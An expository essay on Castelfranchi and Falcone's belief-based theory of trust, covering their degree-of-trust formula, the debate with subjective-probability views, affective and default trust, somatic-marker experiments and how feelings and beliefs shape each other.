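# Castelfranchi and Falcone on Affective and Reasoned Trust

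## What do Castelfranchi and Falcone mean by trust?

Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone are Italian researchers in cognitive science and artificial intelligence at the Institute of Cognitive Sciences and Technologies in Rome, part of the National Research Council. Their theory explains trust in terms of the beliefs and goals of the person who trusts (the trustor). The trusted party (the trustee) may be a person, an institution or a device. The theory centres on reasoned trust, which rests on explicit beliefs about the trustee that the trustor could justify. It also covers trust based on a feeling and trust given by default, on assumptions the trustor has never examined. In *Trust Theory*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2010) treat the explicit form as the "ideal" reference for understanding the others.

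The theory grew out of research on software agents, programs that act with some independence on a user's behalf. By the late 1990s researchers expected such programs to trade and share out work among strangers on open networks. Castelfranchi, Falcone and two colleagues held a workshop on the resulting problems in Minneapolis in 1998. In their report on it, *The challenge of trust*, Falcone and Firozabadi (1999) complained that most models of agents neglected trust and deception. Encryption can secure a message from a trading partner, but it can't show that the partner is solvent. To choose whom to rely on, an agent needs some account of what makes a partner reliable, and the social sciences had no agreed account. In their book Castelfranchi and Falcone review 72 definitions of trust that an earlier survey had collected from management, marketing, psychology and sociology, and find very little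 overlap.

### A relation with five parts

People say they trust a friend or a bank without saying what for. In *Transitivity in Trust*, Falcone and Castelfranchi write trust as a relation with five terms, Trust(X Y C τ gX), in which a trustor X trusts a trustee Y, in a context C, to perform a task τ that would satisfy X's goal gX. Leaving out the task can lead to mistakes about whom to trust. A patient may have great trust in a doctor, who in turn trusts a certain mechanic. Whether the patient should trust the mechanic depends on whether the doctor is a good judge of mechanics, and a patient who knows that garages regularly cheat the doctor will go elsewhere.

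The word "trust" also covers several layers. It can mean an attitude, in which X evaluates Y favourably and expects a good result. It can also mean the decision to rely on Y, or the act of relying, which then creates a social relation between the two. For example, someone may think well of a translation program for years before she needs it. When she receives a contract in a language she cannot read, she decides to let the program translate it, and then uploads the file. She exposes herself to the program's mistakes only when she uploads it. She has then delegated, which in this theory means leaving a task to someone or something else as part of one's own plan. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, call trust the "mental counter-part of delegation". In *Trust*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2020) still deny that it is a single mental state.

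### The goal and the beliefs

Castelfranchi and Falcone hold that only a being with goals and beliefs can trust, though it can trust something that has neither. Without a goal, the trustor would have no stake in what the trustee did and could only predict it. A commuter may be certain that the 7.40 train will be late, but nobody would say he trusts it to be late unless lateness suits him. The goal also determines which qualities matter, since a translation program good enough for a menu may be useless for a contract. Many of the definitions that Castelfranchi and Falcone reviewed leave the goal out or take it for granted.

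X's central beliefs must be that Y can produce the result (competence) and that Y will do so (disposition). X could not rely on a skilled translator who never answers letters, for example. X must also believe that the goal depends on Y, either strongly, because X needs Y to reach it, or weakly, because relying on Y is merely better than not doing so. Together, these support X's belief that X will reach the goal thanks to Y.

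When the trustee has a mind, the belief about disposition is more demanding, because X has to believe that Y intends to do the task, will not abandon the intention halfway, and is confident of being able to do it. Castelfranchi and Falcone write, "It is difficult to trust someone who does not trust himself." This attention to the trustee's will is unusual. *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models* (2026), a study of large language models, compares five accounts of human trust and lists willingness as a component only of Castelfranchi and Falcone's.

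Castelfranchi and Falcone's 1998 paper *Principles of trust for MAS* (multi-agent systems) starts from reliance on objects and tools and works up to trust between people. Trusting an object requires less because, as Falcone and Firozabadi explain, disposition reduces to a belief that the object is accessible and effective. A translation program fits into the scheme in this way.

Even a capable and willing trustee can fail because of circumstances, so X also needs beliefs about opportunity, meaning whether outside conditions help or hinder the task. Castelfranchi and Falcone distinguish internal trust, which is trust in Y's own qualities, from trust in the surroundings. Each can make up for a shortage of the other. For example, a buyer needs less confidence in the individual seller in a well-policed marketplace, and she can accept a riskier setting if she knows the seller is able and loyal.

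At the Minneapolis workshop, some participants objected that people do not really trust those they delegate to, and want a contract for protection. Castelfranchi and Falcone replied that a contract brings a third party into the relation. The trustor trusts an authority to check and punish, and trusts the trustee to keep the promise, out of either honesty or fear of that authority.

### From beliefs to a decision

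Trust comes in degrees, and the theory derives the degree from the strength of the beliefs. Without its subscripts, the formula in the 2000 paper reads:

DoT = DoC[Opp(α, g)] × DoC[Ability(α)] × DoC[WillDo(α, g)]

| Symbol | Meaning | Translation example |
|---|---|---|
| DoT | X's degree of trust in Y for the task τ, between 0 and 1 | the result |
| α, g | the action that Y is to perform, and the goal it should realise | translating the contract; having a version she can read |
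| DoC[…] | degree of credibility: how strongly X holds the belief in the brackets | a number for each belief |
| Opp(α, g) | Y has the opportunity to perform α and so realise g | 0.9 |
| Ability(α) | Y has the ability to perform α | 0.9 |
| WillDo(α, g) | Y will actually perform α | 0.8 (dependability) |

For a trustee with a mind, the last factor is the strength of the belief that Y intends to act multiplied by the strength of the belief that Y will persist. Castelfranchi and Falcone assume that the various strengths are independent. This seems to conflict with another passage in the same paper, where they point out that someone who trusts Y's powers also trusts Y to create opportunities and deal with obstacles.

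The numbers for the translation program are illustrative. The woman with the contract is fairly sure that the program can handle legal prose (0.9), a little less sure that it will work through every clause without dropping any (0.8), and fairly sure that the file is clean and complete (0.9). The product is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648, or about 0.65.

The theory uses a threshold, σ, to turn a degree of trust into a decision, and X relies on Y when DoT > σ. In Falcone and Castelfranchi's example, a trust of 0.6 is just enough to pass a threshold of 0.55. In their simplified version, the threshold reflects only the trustor's character, so a prudent person has a higher one than a reckless person. If the woman's threshold is 0.70, she keeps the contract away from the program, even though each of her three beliefs has a strength of at least 0.8. Her doubts are modest individually, but multiplying the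 beliefs gives a degree of trust too low to pass her threshold.

A different way of combining the beliefs could reverse her decision. *Transitivity in Trust* no longer requires a product, only a function that preserves monotonicity, so that strengthening a belief never lowers the degree of trust. Taking the weakest belief as the degree of trust would also satisfy that condition, and it would give 0.8, so she would upload the file. The 2000 paper offers no measurements to show that people multiply the strengths of their beliefs, so the formula is more convincing as a statement of which beliefs matter, and in which direction they affect trust, than as a way of measuring anyone's trust.

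A high degree of trust is not always enough, either. Castelfranchi and Falcone add a separate limit on acceptable damage, so the woman may refuse if one mistranslated clause could ruin her, no matter how small the chance of error or how large the benefit. A high degree of trust can also be poorly founded, because beliefs without evidence, which they call faith, count towards it along with beliefs supported by evidence. They call a decision "rational" only when good evidence supports the beliefs and the degree of trust is sufficient for the perceived risk.

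### The dispute over subjective probability

This account ends in a number between 0 and 1, which raises the question of whether the number alone would be enough to define trust. In 1988, the sociologist Diego Gambetta defined trust as a level of subjective probability, the trustor's own estimate of how likely someone is to perform a certain action. Another sociologist, James Coleman, treated trusting as placing a bet. As Cohen (2014) explains in *Genuine, non-calculative trust with calculative antecedents*, Coleman's rule is that a rational person bets when the ratio of the chance of winning to the chance of losing exceeds the ratio of the possible loss to the possible gain. In symbols, this is p/(1 − p) > L/G, where p is the probability of success, L is the loss and G is the gain.

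Coleman's example was a London merchant bank that lent a Norwegian shipowner £200,000 after a telephone call, with no contract. In *Calculativeness, Trust, and Economic Organization* (1993), the economist Oliver Williamson reexamined the loan and concluded that describing it in terms of trust only caused confusion. He argued that the risk was worth taking because the bank knew the shipowner better than other lenders did and had the best prospect of future business with him. Williamson reserved the word "trust" for special relations such as those between family, friends and lovers.

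This position is strong because it needs only one quantity and connects it directly to a theory of choice. It also leaves room for reasons. Furlong, in *The Conceptualization of 'Trust' in Economic Thought*, describes the probabilities as "Bayesian", meaning that a person can attach one to any future event and that it captures every belief relevant to the decision. A belief in the program's ability would then matter only by raising the probability of a good translation. The threshold also has an economic interpretation, since by Coleman's rule 0.70 is right for someone who stands to lose a little over twice what she might gain.

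Castelfranchi and Falcone concede much of this. They agree that trust implies a subjective probability of success, and that if it were nothing more, Williamson would be right to discard the notion. But they object to discarding the beliefs from which the probability comes, because two equal probabilities can rest on different beliefs and call for different remedies. Suppose that the program's ability and dependability are both 0.9, but the contract is a poor scan, so the belief about opportunity falls to 0.8. The product is again 0.648, but the remedy now is a cleaner copy, and switching programs would be wasted effort. In the original case, a cleaner copy would not address her main doubt, and she should look for a more dependable program. She could not choose between these remedies from the probability alone, since it is about 0.65 in both cases.

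The beliefs also explain which facts are worth finding out. Castelfranchi and Falcone imagine an anxious father, Mr Brown, whose daughter is out with a young man from his son's school. He asks his son about the young man's character, education and morals, rather than the probability of an assault. He has no interest in the colour of the young man's car. A theory that contains only the probability cannot explain why he wants some facts about the young man and not others.

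*Trust Dynamics*, a later paper from their group, argues that the effect of an outcome on trust depends on how the trustor interprets it, so success doesn't always increase trust and failure doesn't always decrease it. If a translation program gets a document wrong because the scan was illegible, the woman using it has little reason to think worse of the program.

Falcone, Pezzulo and colleagues (2005) tested part of this in simulation. In *Contract Nets for Evaluating Agent Trustworthiness*, they compared three kinds of artificial trustor. One picked trustees at random, another judged them only by past performance, and the third modelled their abilities, their motivation and the effect of the environment. They report that the third kind did better. This result supports using information about causes. It is weaker evidence against the economists, because a subjective probability can also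 draw on that information, and the purely statistical trustor never received it.

The two sides disagree about whether the beliefs are parts of trust or only its causes. Cohen separates what trust is from why someone trusts, and argues that under Coleman's and Gambetta's definitions even a banker who lends on gut feeling is making a calculated bet. An economist could use the same separation against Castelfranchi and Falcone, agreeing that remedies depend on the beliefs but keeping the word "trust" for the resulting expectation. The argument from remedies shows that a useful theory must represent the beliefs, but it doesn't by itself settle whether the word "trust" should cover them.

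The disagreement is substantive on one point. Castelfranchi and Falcone hold that people facing the same overall probability may decide differently depending on where the doubt lies. For example, one person says of a colleague, "I completely trust him but he cannot succeed", while another thinks the job is easy but doubts the colleague. They support the claim with examples like these, not with an experiment. The simple rule DoT > σ does not produce this difference, because equal degrees of trust fall on the same side of the same threshold. Producing it requires separate minimums for particular beliefs, which their model allows. Someone who accepted an overall degree of 0.60 but insisted on at least 0.85 for dependability would refuse the program in the original case and use it on the poor scan. Coleman's bettor should make the same choice in both cases, because the chances and the stakes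 are the same.

Later formal work uses both probabilities and beliefs. *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (2019) is inspired by Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory and motivated by relations between humans and robots. It assigns probabilities to beliefs and defines the degree of trust as an expectation weighted by those probabilities.

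## How does trust based on feeling differ from trust based on reasons?

The woman with the contract can give grounds for each of her beliefs about the translation program, but people often trust or distrust without being able to give any. A traveller leaves her suitcase with a stranger because something about him puts her at ease, and a patient feels wary of a surgeon with an excellent record. Castelfranchi (2000), in *Affective Appraisal versus Cognitive Evaluation in Social Emotions and Interactions*, distinguished two ways of finding something good or bad and used trust to illustrate the difference. An evaluation is an explicit judgement that something is good or bad for a given goal. An appraisal, in his usage, is an immediate, unreasoned reaction of attraction or aversion. Reasoned trust rests on evaluations of the trustee, and affective trust rests on an appraisal.

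In the paper, Castelfranchi criticised the computer models of emotion of the day for leaving out the beliefs and goals inside complex emotions such as shame, and for ignoring the fact that people feel their emotions. The fifth chapter of *Trust Theory* is devoted to affective and intuitive trust, although Castelfranchi and Falcone admit in the introduction that they deliberately neglected emotional trust a little. Psychologists of emotion commonly use "appraisal" for any assessment of what an event means for someone's well-being, however thoughtful, and Castelfranchi sometimes uses the word in this wider sense too.

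### Evaluation and appraisal

Suppose two parents are choosing a childminder for their son, who has asthma. The mother learns from the references that one candidate has trained in first aid, concludes that the candidate would look after the boy well, and so trusts her. The father comes to trust the same candidate because he feels at ease with her within a minute of meeting her.

The mother's conclusion rests on a belief about the candidate and a goal that makes the belief important. If the boy were healthy, the training would matter less to her. The meeting makes the father feel at ease. Castelfranchi (2011), in *For a 'Cognitive Anatomy' of Human Emotions*, describes such feelings as an "immediate, unreasoned, non-declarative appraisal" of the situation that arouses them. "Non-declarative" here means that the reaction does not take the form of a statement, so nothing in it could be true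 or false.

Other people can therefore argue with the mother more easily than with the father. If a friend tells her that the first-aid certificate has expired, and she believes him, she has a reason to think less of the candidate. The father can describe his feeling and guess at its cause, perhaps that the candidate's voice resembles his aunt's. That would explain his ease but not justify it, and he may feel just as comfortable after noticing the resemblance.

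People also acquire evaluations and appraisals differently. A person can get an evaluation from a single sentence in a reference, or infer it from other beliefs. Appraisals come largely from emotional learning. In Castelfranchi's account, a felt state works as an internal reward or punishment. The person associates it with the episode in which it occurred, and becomes more or less likely to repeat what he did. A father who has come home to a happy child several times may become more willing to leave the boy with people of a certain manner. Castelfranchi adds that a feeling can reinforce an action without being the person's reason for acting. The father acts because he wants his son to be safe, and the pleasant feeling comes with that.

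Some reactions, such as fright after an explosion, need hardly any interpretation. Castelfranchi holds that such fright involves "no real evaluation and prediction of a possible danger", only an automatic response. Other reactions begin with a thought. People blush at what they imagine others think of them, and the father might feel dread just from picturing his son short of breath in a stranger's house. A reaction is an appraisal if it comes without reasoning about whether the thing is good or bad, though it can still depend on a sophisticated understanding of the situation.

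Trust based on feeling also leads to action differently. In reasoned trust, the trustor's beliefs yield a degree of trust, which she compares with a threshold, whereas in affective trust an appraisal makes an option attractive or repellent before she has compared anything. Fell and Bruza (2022) report in *Proto-trust and trust attribution* that *Trust Theory* describes emotion as an "activator" of the goals relevant to trusting. They also quote Castelfranchi's earlier description of the emotional side of trust as "a feeling of confidence in a given environment or in a person". An environment is a much vaguer object than a trustee with a task, and someone who feels safe in a quiet neighbourhood may be unable to say whom he trusts or what he trusts them to do.

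Castelfranchi also asks why the feeling should matter if a system could produce the same behaviour without it. He takes an example from the computer scientist Rosalind Picard, who imagined a planet-exploring robot that detects damage and enters a state she calls fear. It diverts power to its motors, flees and sends a call for help. Castelfranchi replies that this description lacks the most typical part of fear. He argues that feeling gives an organism a disturbance it is driven to relieve, a reward or punishment to learn from, and an appraisal of its situation. He also holds that nothing can feel without a body. It follows that a software agent could have reasoned trust, which needs only beliefs and goals, but could not have affective trust.

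Research on faces supports the claim that some judgements of trustworthiness come too quickly for deliberation. Fell and Bruza cite experiments by Alexander Todorov and colleagues in which people judged the trustworthiness of a face after seeing it for 33 milliseconds. Nikolaas Oosterhof and Todorov also found that two dimensions, dominance and valence, were enough to account for people's judgements of many traits from faces. Valence, meaning how positive or negative the impression was, correlated so highly with trustworthiness that researchers later renamed it after that trait. These findings fit an immediate reaction of attraction or aversion very well. They are weaker evidence about trust as Castelfranchi and Falcone define it, because the participants had no task to delegate and nothing to lose, and may have been reporting whether they liked the face.

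Management researchers use "affective trust" in another sense. Following a 1995 study by Daniel McAllister, they generally mean trust between people who care about each other, often after long contact and sharing personal information. Colleagues of twenty years may be able to give excellent reasons for such trust. The father's ease with a woman he has just met is affective in Castelfranchi's sense but hardly in McAllister's.

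### Default trust

Much trust involves neither an examined belief nor a feeling. In the foreword to *Trust Theory*, the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge describes arriving to lecture at nine on a Monday morning, trusting that his students will attend, while they trust that he will be there. Usually neither side needs to think about it. The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), compared such trust to air, which people notice only when it becomes scarce or polluted.

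Castelfranchi and Falcone call both this kind of trust and the felt kind "implicit", but the word means different things in the two cases. Castelfranchi's 2011 paper defines an implicit belief as one that a person has not stored in memory but could derive from what she already believes. Castelfranchi remembers that Buenos Aires is the capital of Argentina. He has no stored belief that it is not the capital of Greece, but he could work that out if asked. Similarly, a lecturer who knows the timetable and his students could conclude that the hall will not be empty, even if he never has.

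A felt appraisal has occurred and can quicken the pulse or make someone step back, whereas an implicit belief is one the person could derive but hasn't yet. Castelfranchi says that until it is derived, it "has no effect", so someone can hold contradictory beliefs without noticing. A commuter who reads her messages while crossing a bridge every morning has default trust in it. A nervous visitor who feels reassured by the same bridge's solidity has affective trust. If the bridge begins to sway, the commuter may wonder whether it is safe and may feel afraid, but before that she had neither a view nor a feeling about it.

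This definition creates a difficulty for default trust, because an implicit belief that has no effect cannot be what makes the lecturer take his bus. *Trust Theory* suggests a solution in its introduction, which describes one group of implicit forms as "routine-based, mindless, and automated". Castelfranchi and Falcone say that the ingredients of reasoned trust are present in implicit trust only potentially, or in a "tacit, procedural way", as part of how someone does things. On this reading, the lecturer takes the bus out of habit, and no doubt arises to stop him. He would reach the belief that his students will come if a colleague asked why he was bothering. Default trust then differs from reasoned trust in what produces the action, even though the lecturer could defend his action afterwards with the same beliefs.

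Castelfranchi also distinguishes implicit beliefs from feelings in his account of hope. Someone who is 70% sure that something will happen is implicitly 30% sure that it will not. (He allows for ignorance too, so a person might put 45% on one side, 30% on the other and leave 25% uncommitted.) Every hope therefore implies a possible worry, but the worry becomes an emotion only if the person makes the belief explicit and attends to it, at least briefly. A woman who gives a translation program a 65% chance of getting her contract right may feel no unease until someone mentions the 35% chance that it will get it wrong.

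Castelfranchi separates trust that is felt from trust that is taken for granted, but other theories of intuitive trust tend to merge them. Fell and Bruza describe one by the sociologists Dustin Stoltz and Omar Lizardo, who divide trust into deliberative and intuitive kinds. In their theory, intuitive trust draws on sensations from inside the body. It is also always present, because any deliberate decision to trust rests on a "diffuse social penumbra" of other things that people take on faith. These two descriptions fit different cases, since the lecturer relies on the bus company, the electricity supply and the university's payroll office but on an ordinary morning feels nothing about any of them.

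### Somatic markers and the gambling experiment

Castelfranchi uses the neurologist Antonio Damasio's idea of the somatic marker to explain how a feeling becomes attached to a prospect. As Castelfranchi summarises it, a somatic marker is a positive or negative emotional reaction in the brain to the thought of a scenario. It makes the scenario attractive or repulsive and so biases the choice in advance. The marker may be only the brain's trace of an earlier bodily reaction, so the body need not react again. Castelfranchi suggests that whenever people can properly say they "feel" a mental state, such a marker or some other perception of their own state is involved. People can feel a need or a desire, and in an extended sense hope or trust, but they cannot feel an intention. He concedes that the claim is probably too strong, because people also use the word "feel" metaphorically.

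Castelfranchi's 2000 paper cites an experiment on whether such reactions can guide people before they have reasons. Antoine Bechara, Hanna Damasio and colleagues reported it in *Deciding Advantageously before Knowing the Advantageous Strategy* (1997). Ten healthy people and six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, received $2,000 in play money and drew cards from four decks. Each card from decks A and B paid $100, and each card from C and D paid $50. Some cards also carried penalties, which were much larger in A and B. For every ten cards drawn, players had a net loss of $250 from A or B and a net gain of $250 from C or D. They did not know this, or that the game would stop after 100 cards.

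The experimenters measured each player's skin conductance, which rises with sweating and so indicates arousal. After the first 20 cards, and then after every ten, they asked the players what they knew about the game and how they felt about it. While the healthy players still said they had no idea what was going on, their skin conductance began to rise just before they drew from the bad decks, and they began to avoid those decks. By about card 50, all of them reported a hunch that decks A and B were riskier. By about card 80, seven of the ten could explain why. The other three never could, but they still chose well. None of the patients showed the anticipatory rise or reported a hunch. Three of the six eventually worked out which decks were bad but continued to choose badly.

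Bechara and colleagues concluded that unconscious biases guide behaviour before conscious knowledge does. If they were right, an appraisal can come before any evaluation, and a person can act well on a reaction she could not justify.

Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged this in 2004, in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*. They suspected that open questions such as "tell me all you know" had missed much of what the players knew. They ran the same game with more detailed questions, asking players to rate each deck from −10 to +10, estimate what it would pay, and name the deck they would pick if they had to stay with one. Players who chose well nearly always had conscious knowledge that favoured the better decks. Their answers revealed the right strategy more reliably than their choices did.

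Bechara and colleagues replied in 2005 that their hypothesis had never required the emotional signals to be unconscious. They held that the signals assist decisions whether or not the person also has knowledge, and they pointed to the patients who understood the game and still lost. Those patients are better evidence than the healthy players' early silence, because they had the knowledge and it did not help them. But in the same year, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah found another possible explanation for the patients' losses. In the original game, the bad decks look best at first because their heavy penalties come later, so players have to abandon an early preference. When Fellows and Farah reordered the cards so that the penalties came early, patients with similar damage chose about as well as healthy people. The patients may have trouble reversing what they first learned, which would explain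 their losses without a missing bodily signal.

Maia and McClelland's result does little to undermine the distinction between evaluation and appraisal, since a player can dislike a deck and also know that it loses money. But it weakens the evidence that the dislike acts alone or comes before the knowledge. It also affects how researchers should identify affective trust, because a trustor who gives no reasons when asked a vague question may give several when asked a more specific one. The experiment bears only indirectly on trust, since the players were learning the payoffs of cards and nobody asked them whether they trusted a deck.

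### Is trust itself an emotional attitude?

For Castelfranchi and Falcone, trust through feeling is only one form of trust, while some philosophers hold that all genuine trust is emotional. Karen Jones, in *Trust as an Affective Attitude* (1996), defines trust as optimism that another person's goodwill and competence will extend to the matter at hand, together with an expectation that the thought of being counted on will move that person to respond well. This optimism is a way of seeing someone that directs what the trustor notices and how she interprets it, not a passing sensation. A woman can trust her brother in this sense while she is asleep, so this trust differs from an appraisal in Castelfranchi's sense, which is a reaction that occurs at a particular time.

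Jones argues that this explains why people cannot trust at will and why trust often survives contrary evidence. Those points are not decisive, because beliefs behave in much the same way. Nobody can decide to believe that the moon is hollow, and people cling to opinions against the evidence. A stronger argument that trust is not simply a belief in someone's reliability is that a person can have the belief without the trust. For example, years of good conduct may convince a man that his wife will not deceive him again, yet he may still be unable to trust her.

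Bernd Lahno reaches a similar view by distinguishing trust from mere reliance. In *On the Emotional Character of Trust* (2001), he argues that a trustor regards the other person as a participant in a relationship, towards whom gratitude and resentment make sense, and sees shared values or norms as motivating them both. An employer who counts on her accountant only because fraud would land him in prison relies on him without trusting him. Lahno concludes that more information and stiffer penalties can reduce risk but do not by themselves produce trust. Castelfranchi and Falcone, by contrast, count confidence in a partner who fears punishment as a kind of trust.

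In the introduction to *Trust Theory*, Castelfranchi and Falcone explicitly reject the view that "The only true trust is the moral and personal one". They treat trust in another person's morality, or in his willingness to adopt one's goals, as an important type of trust between people. In their 2020 chapter, they deny that trust is a single mental state and say that it combines rationality with feeling. Their account also allows for trust in a translation program, which Jones's definition excludes because a program has no goodwill to be optimistic about.

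This is partly a disagreement about the word "trust", since both sides can distinguish counting on a friend from counting on a bridge. Jones and Lahno have the better account of betrayal. People who relied on a bridge may be shocked or injured when it fails, but only someone who expected goodwill or loyalty can feel betrayed. Castelfranchi and Falcone use a wider notion of trust, so they have to add that expectation for trust between people.

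Castelfranchi and Falcone's account makes it easier to describe the husband, who judges his wife reliable but is still repelled by the thought of depending on her. Jones can say that he believes she is reliable without trusting her, which is how he would put it himself. But he might also leave his savings with her because of that belief, and lie awake over it. Explaining what he does takes both the judgement and the feeling, so a theory that reserves the word "trust" for one of them still needs the other.

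## How do feelings and reasons affect each other in their model?

A person's judgement of a trustee and their feeling about the trustee may influence each other. The husband who lies awake over his savings may notice small signs that his wife is hiding something, and a patient who feels at ease with a surgeon may stop asking about the surgeon's record. In his 2011 chapter, Castelfranchi described a mechanism for such effects, in which beliefs can produce feelings and feelings can strengthen beliefs.

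His worked examples are fear and hope, and he mentions trust only in passing, as when he notes that explicit trust, like hope, is never completely certain. The link to trust comes from the 2010 book, where Castelfranchi and Falcone set out to show how affective trust influences reason-based trust. According to Fell and Bruza, the book describes affective trust as a feeling that comes from perceiving and appraising the world in a "more or less explicit" way. On that description, a feeling of trust could begin with a thought or with a bare impression, and the 2011 chapter describes a route for each. Applying the steps of those routes to trust is still an inference from the examples of fear and hope.

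### From a belief to a feeling

Suppose a man thinks he may lose his job and wants to keep it. Castelfranchi writes this combination as

Bel%(x, p) & Goal%(x, ~p)

Here x is the man and p is the loss of his job. He believes that p will happen, and he has the goal that it not happen. The percentage signs stand for how certain he is and how much he cares.

He could have both the belief and the goal and remain calm, so the two together are not yet fear. In Castelfranchi's account, he feels fear only when his body also reacts to the prospect of losing his job, perhaps with a tremble, and he perceives that reaction and attributes it to the prospect. The attribution turns his gloomy forecast into a fear and his trembling, which might have been a chill, into a "tremor of fear".

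Hope develops in the same way, from the thought of a good outcome to a feeling of trepidation. Castelfranchi predicts that the bodily reaction in fear will be stronger when the goal matters more, the expectation is firmer and the moment of finding out is closer. He reports no measurements to support this. He calls this route from thought to feeling top-down because it starts from an interpretation, and an idea can set it off without any outside stimulus.

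The mother who chose a childminder from references could come to affective trust this way. She believes the candidate will look after her son well, pictures him safe, feels herself relax and attributes the relief to the candidate. She would then have both her reasons and a feeling of trust that they produced.

### From a feeling to a belief

The other route, which Castelfranchi calls bottom-up, starts with a stimulus. A walker leaps back when something darts under his foot, before he thinks of danger. He feels his heart pounding, interprets this as a sign of a threat and comes to believe there is one. The new belief may then confirm the bodily reaction. Meanwhile he is working out what he saw, and he may discover it was a leaf.

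The father's trust in the childminder fits this route. He felt at ease within a minute of meeting her, and he may then explain his ease by concluding that she is good with children. He would then have a belief that he can state and defend, although he reached it from a feeling. If a friend asks why he trusts her, he may give that belief as his reason.

Both routes include an attribution, and people can get it wrong. The father may have relaxed because the room was warm. *Feeling and Believing*, by Jennifer Dunn and Maurice Schweitzer (2005), reports five experiments on this kind of error. They aroused emotions that had nothing to do with the trustee and then measured trust. Happiness and gratitude increased it, and anger reduced it. The emotions had no effect when people knew what had caused them, or when they already knew the trustee well. This is good evidence for the attribution step,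 because the emotions changed trust only when people could mistake them for a reaction to the trustee.

### Feeling as evidence

Castelfranchi summarises the inference from feeling to belief as "Since I feel fear, there should be danger". The stronger the feeling, the stronger the belief. He calls this an "anomalous" and not very rational source of belief, because the feeling's credibility depends only on its intensity.

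People can separate how forcefully an ordinary source speaks from how credible it is. If a neighbour shouts that a bridge is unsafe, the shouting does not make him more credible, and a sensible listener asks what he knows about bridges. Someone who uses her own fear as evidence makes no such check, and the stronger the fear is, the more she believes it. Her fear also combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be, which a careful decision would keep separate. Castelfranchi suggests that people may even value a thing more because they are afraid of losing it.

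The problem seems worse in the top-down route, although Castelfranchi does not draw this contrast. If a belief produced the feeling, using the feeling to support the belief counts the same evidence twice. A bottom-up feeling may contain new information, because past episodes have shaped the person's reactions. Castelfranchi also sets no limit on how far a belief and a feeling can strengthen each other.

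The translation example shows how this could change a decision. The calculation is an illustration and does not come from Castelfranchi and Falcone. The woman with the contract did not use the program, because her degree of trust in it, about 0.65, was below her threshold of 0.70. Now suppose that the program greets her in a calm, courteous manner. She feels reassured, takes the feeling as a sign that the program will not skip any clauses, and raises her belief in its dependability from 0.80 to 0.95, while her beliefs about opportunity and ability stay at 0.9:

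0.9 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.7695, or about 0.77

She uploads the contract, although she has learned nothing about how often the program skips clauses. A weaker feeling would also have been enough, since any dependability estimate above about 0.86 raises the product above 0.70. A reader couldn't tell from the three numbers that a feeling raised her estimate, because the formula gives beliefs without evidence the same weight as beliefs with evidence.

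Her reassurance could be justified if a calm manner were a good sign of dependability. If we treat the strength of her belief as a probability, its odds have risen from 4:1 to 19:1. By Bayes' rule, that increase is correct only if the manner is 4.75 times as common among dependable programs as among undependable ones. If manufacturers give both kinds the same manner, it is not evidence of dependability, and her belief should stay at 0.80.

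The extra confidence also affects how she will feel if the translation is bad. Castelfranchi suggests, as a first approximation, that the strength of disappointment equals the importance of the failed goal multiplied by how certain the person was of reaching it. If her certainty of success matches her degree of trust, the reassuring manner would make her disappointment about 19% greater. In his account, people also learn from disappointment because it acts as a punishment, so the next calm and courteous program might make her uneasy.

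### When feeling and evidence disagree

A patient may know that a surgeon has an excellent record and still feel uneasy around him. Her unease is an appraisal rather than a statement, so it does not strictly contradict the record. But it can discourage her from having the operation, and if she turns it into a belief, such as "he will make a mistake", that belief conflicts with her evidence.

In the model, her unease could affect the decision in several ways. It could weaken her belief in the surgeon's competence and so reduce her degree of trust. It could make a failed operation seem so bad that the possible harm exceeds the most she will accept. It could also repel her directly, as a somatic marker would, without changing her beliefs. Castelfranchi does not specify which of these will happen or how large the effect will be, and the formula for the degree of trust has no term for feeling.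 Fell and Bruza mention the 2010 book's account of affective trust and then say that the interaction between intuitive and deliberative trust "has not yet been adequately addressed".

Castelfranchi and Falcone also give no explicit rule about whether feelings or reasons should prevail. They hold that the implicit forms of trust serve the same functions as the explicit ones, which explains why either can guide a person but doesn't rank them. Their definition of a rational decision to trust offers a partial answer, because it requires good evidence for the beliefs. By that standard, the woman who uploaded her contract decided irrationally, even though her degree of trust was high enough. It also seems to favour the surgeon's record over the patient's unease.

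That verdict depends on whether a feeling can ever be good evidence. Castelfranchi's account of emotional learning suggests that it sometimes can. A nurse who has watched hundreds of operations may feel uneasy about a surgeon without being able to explain why, and her unease may reflect differences she has learned to detect. The patient has met two surgeons in her life, so her unease probably has more to do with this one's manner. A reasonable rule, which Castelfranchi does not propose, would weight a feeling by how well that person's feelings have predicted results in similar cases. It would also remove the anomaly, because the feeling's credibility would no longer depend on its intensity.

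According to Castelfranchi, whether an uncertain person feels hope or worry depends on which outcome they think about. If feelings also strengthen beliefs, two people could start from the same mixed evidence and reach very different beliefs. One might think about the 65% chance of a good translation, feel hopeful and become surer that it will be good, while the other thinks about the 35% chance of a bad one, worries and becomes surer that it will be bad. This prediction comes from combining two of his claims, and an experiment could test it by directing people's attention to one outcome or the other.

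### Other people's emotions and an atmosphere of trust

A trustor may also respond to what the trustee feels. Castelfranchi and Falcone's book has a section on basing trust on the trustee's emotions, and another on the "possible" affective basis of generalised trust (trust in people at large, including strangers) and of a "trust atmosphere". These two sections and one on "layers and paths" take up only about two pages.

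Castelfranchi's analysis of shame and guilt suggests how another person's emotions could support reasoned trust. A builder whose repair has leaked might feel either one. If he is ashamed, he shares the standard the customer judges him by, believes she thinks badly of him, and wants to be less exposed. If he feels guilty, he believes he caused harm he could have avoided, and he wants to make up for it and not do it again. Castelfranchi says that shame tends to make people passive, whereas guilt moves them to repair the damage. A customer deciding whether to let the builder try again therefore has more reason to trust him if he feels guilty than if he feels ashamed.

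She can judge the builder's emotions from his behaviour, but not with certainty. Castelfranchi holds that people can neither fake nor suppress a blush, which makes it a useful sign that the builder cares about her opinion. But a blush doesn't prove guilt, because innocent people also blush when they think others suspect them. She also needs to know what an emotion is about, since she has more reason to trust a builder who is furious with himself than one who is furious with her. Trust based on these judgements is reasoned, because she is reasoning about his feelings. If she relaxed only because he seemed relaxed, her trust would be affective.

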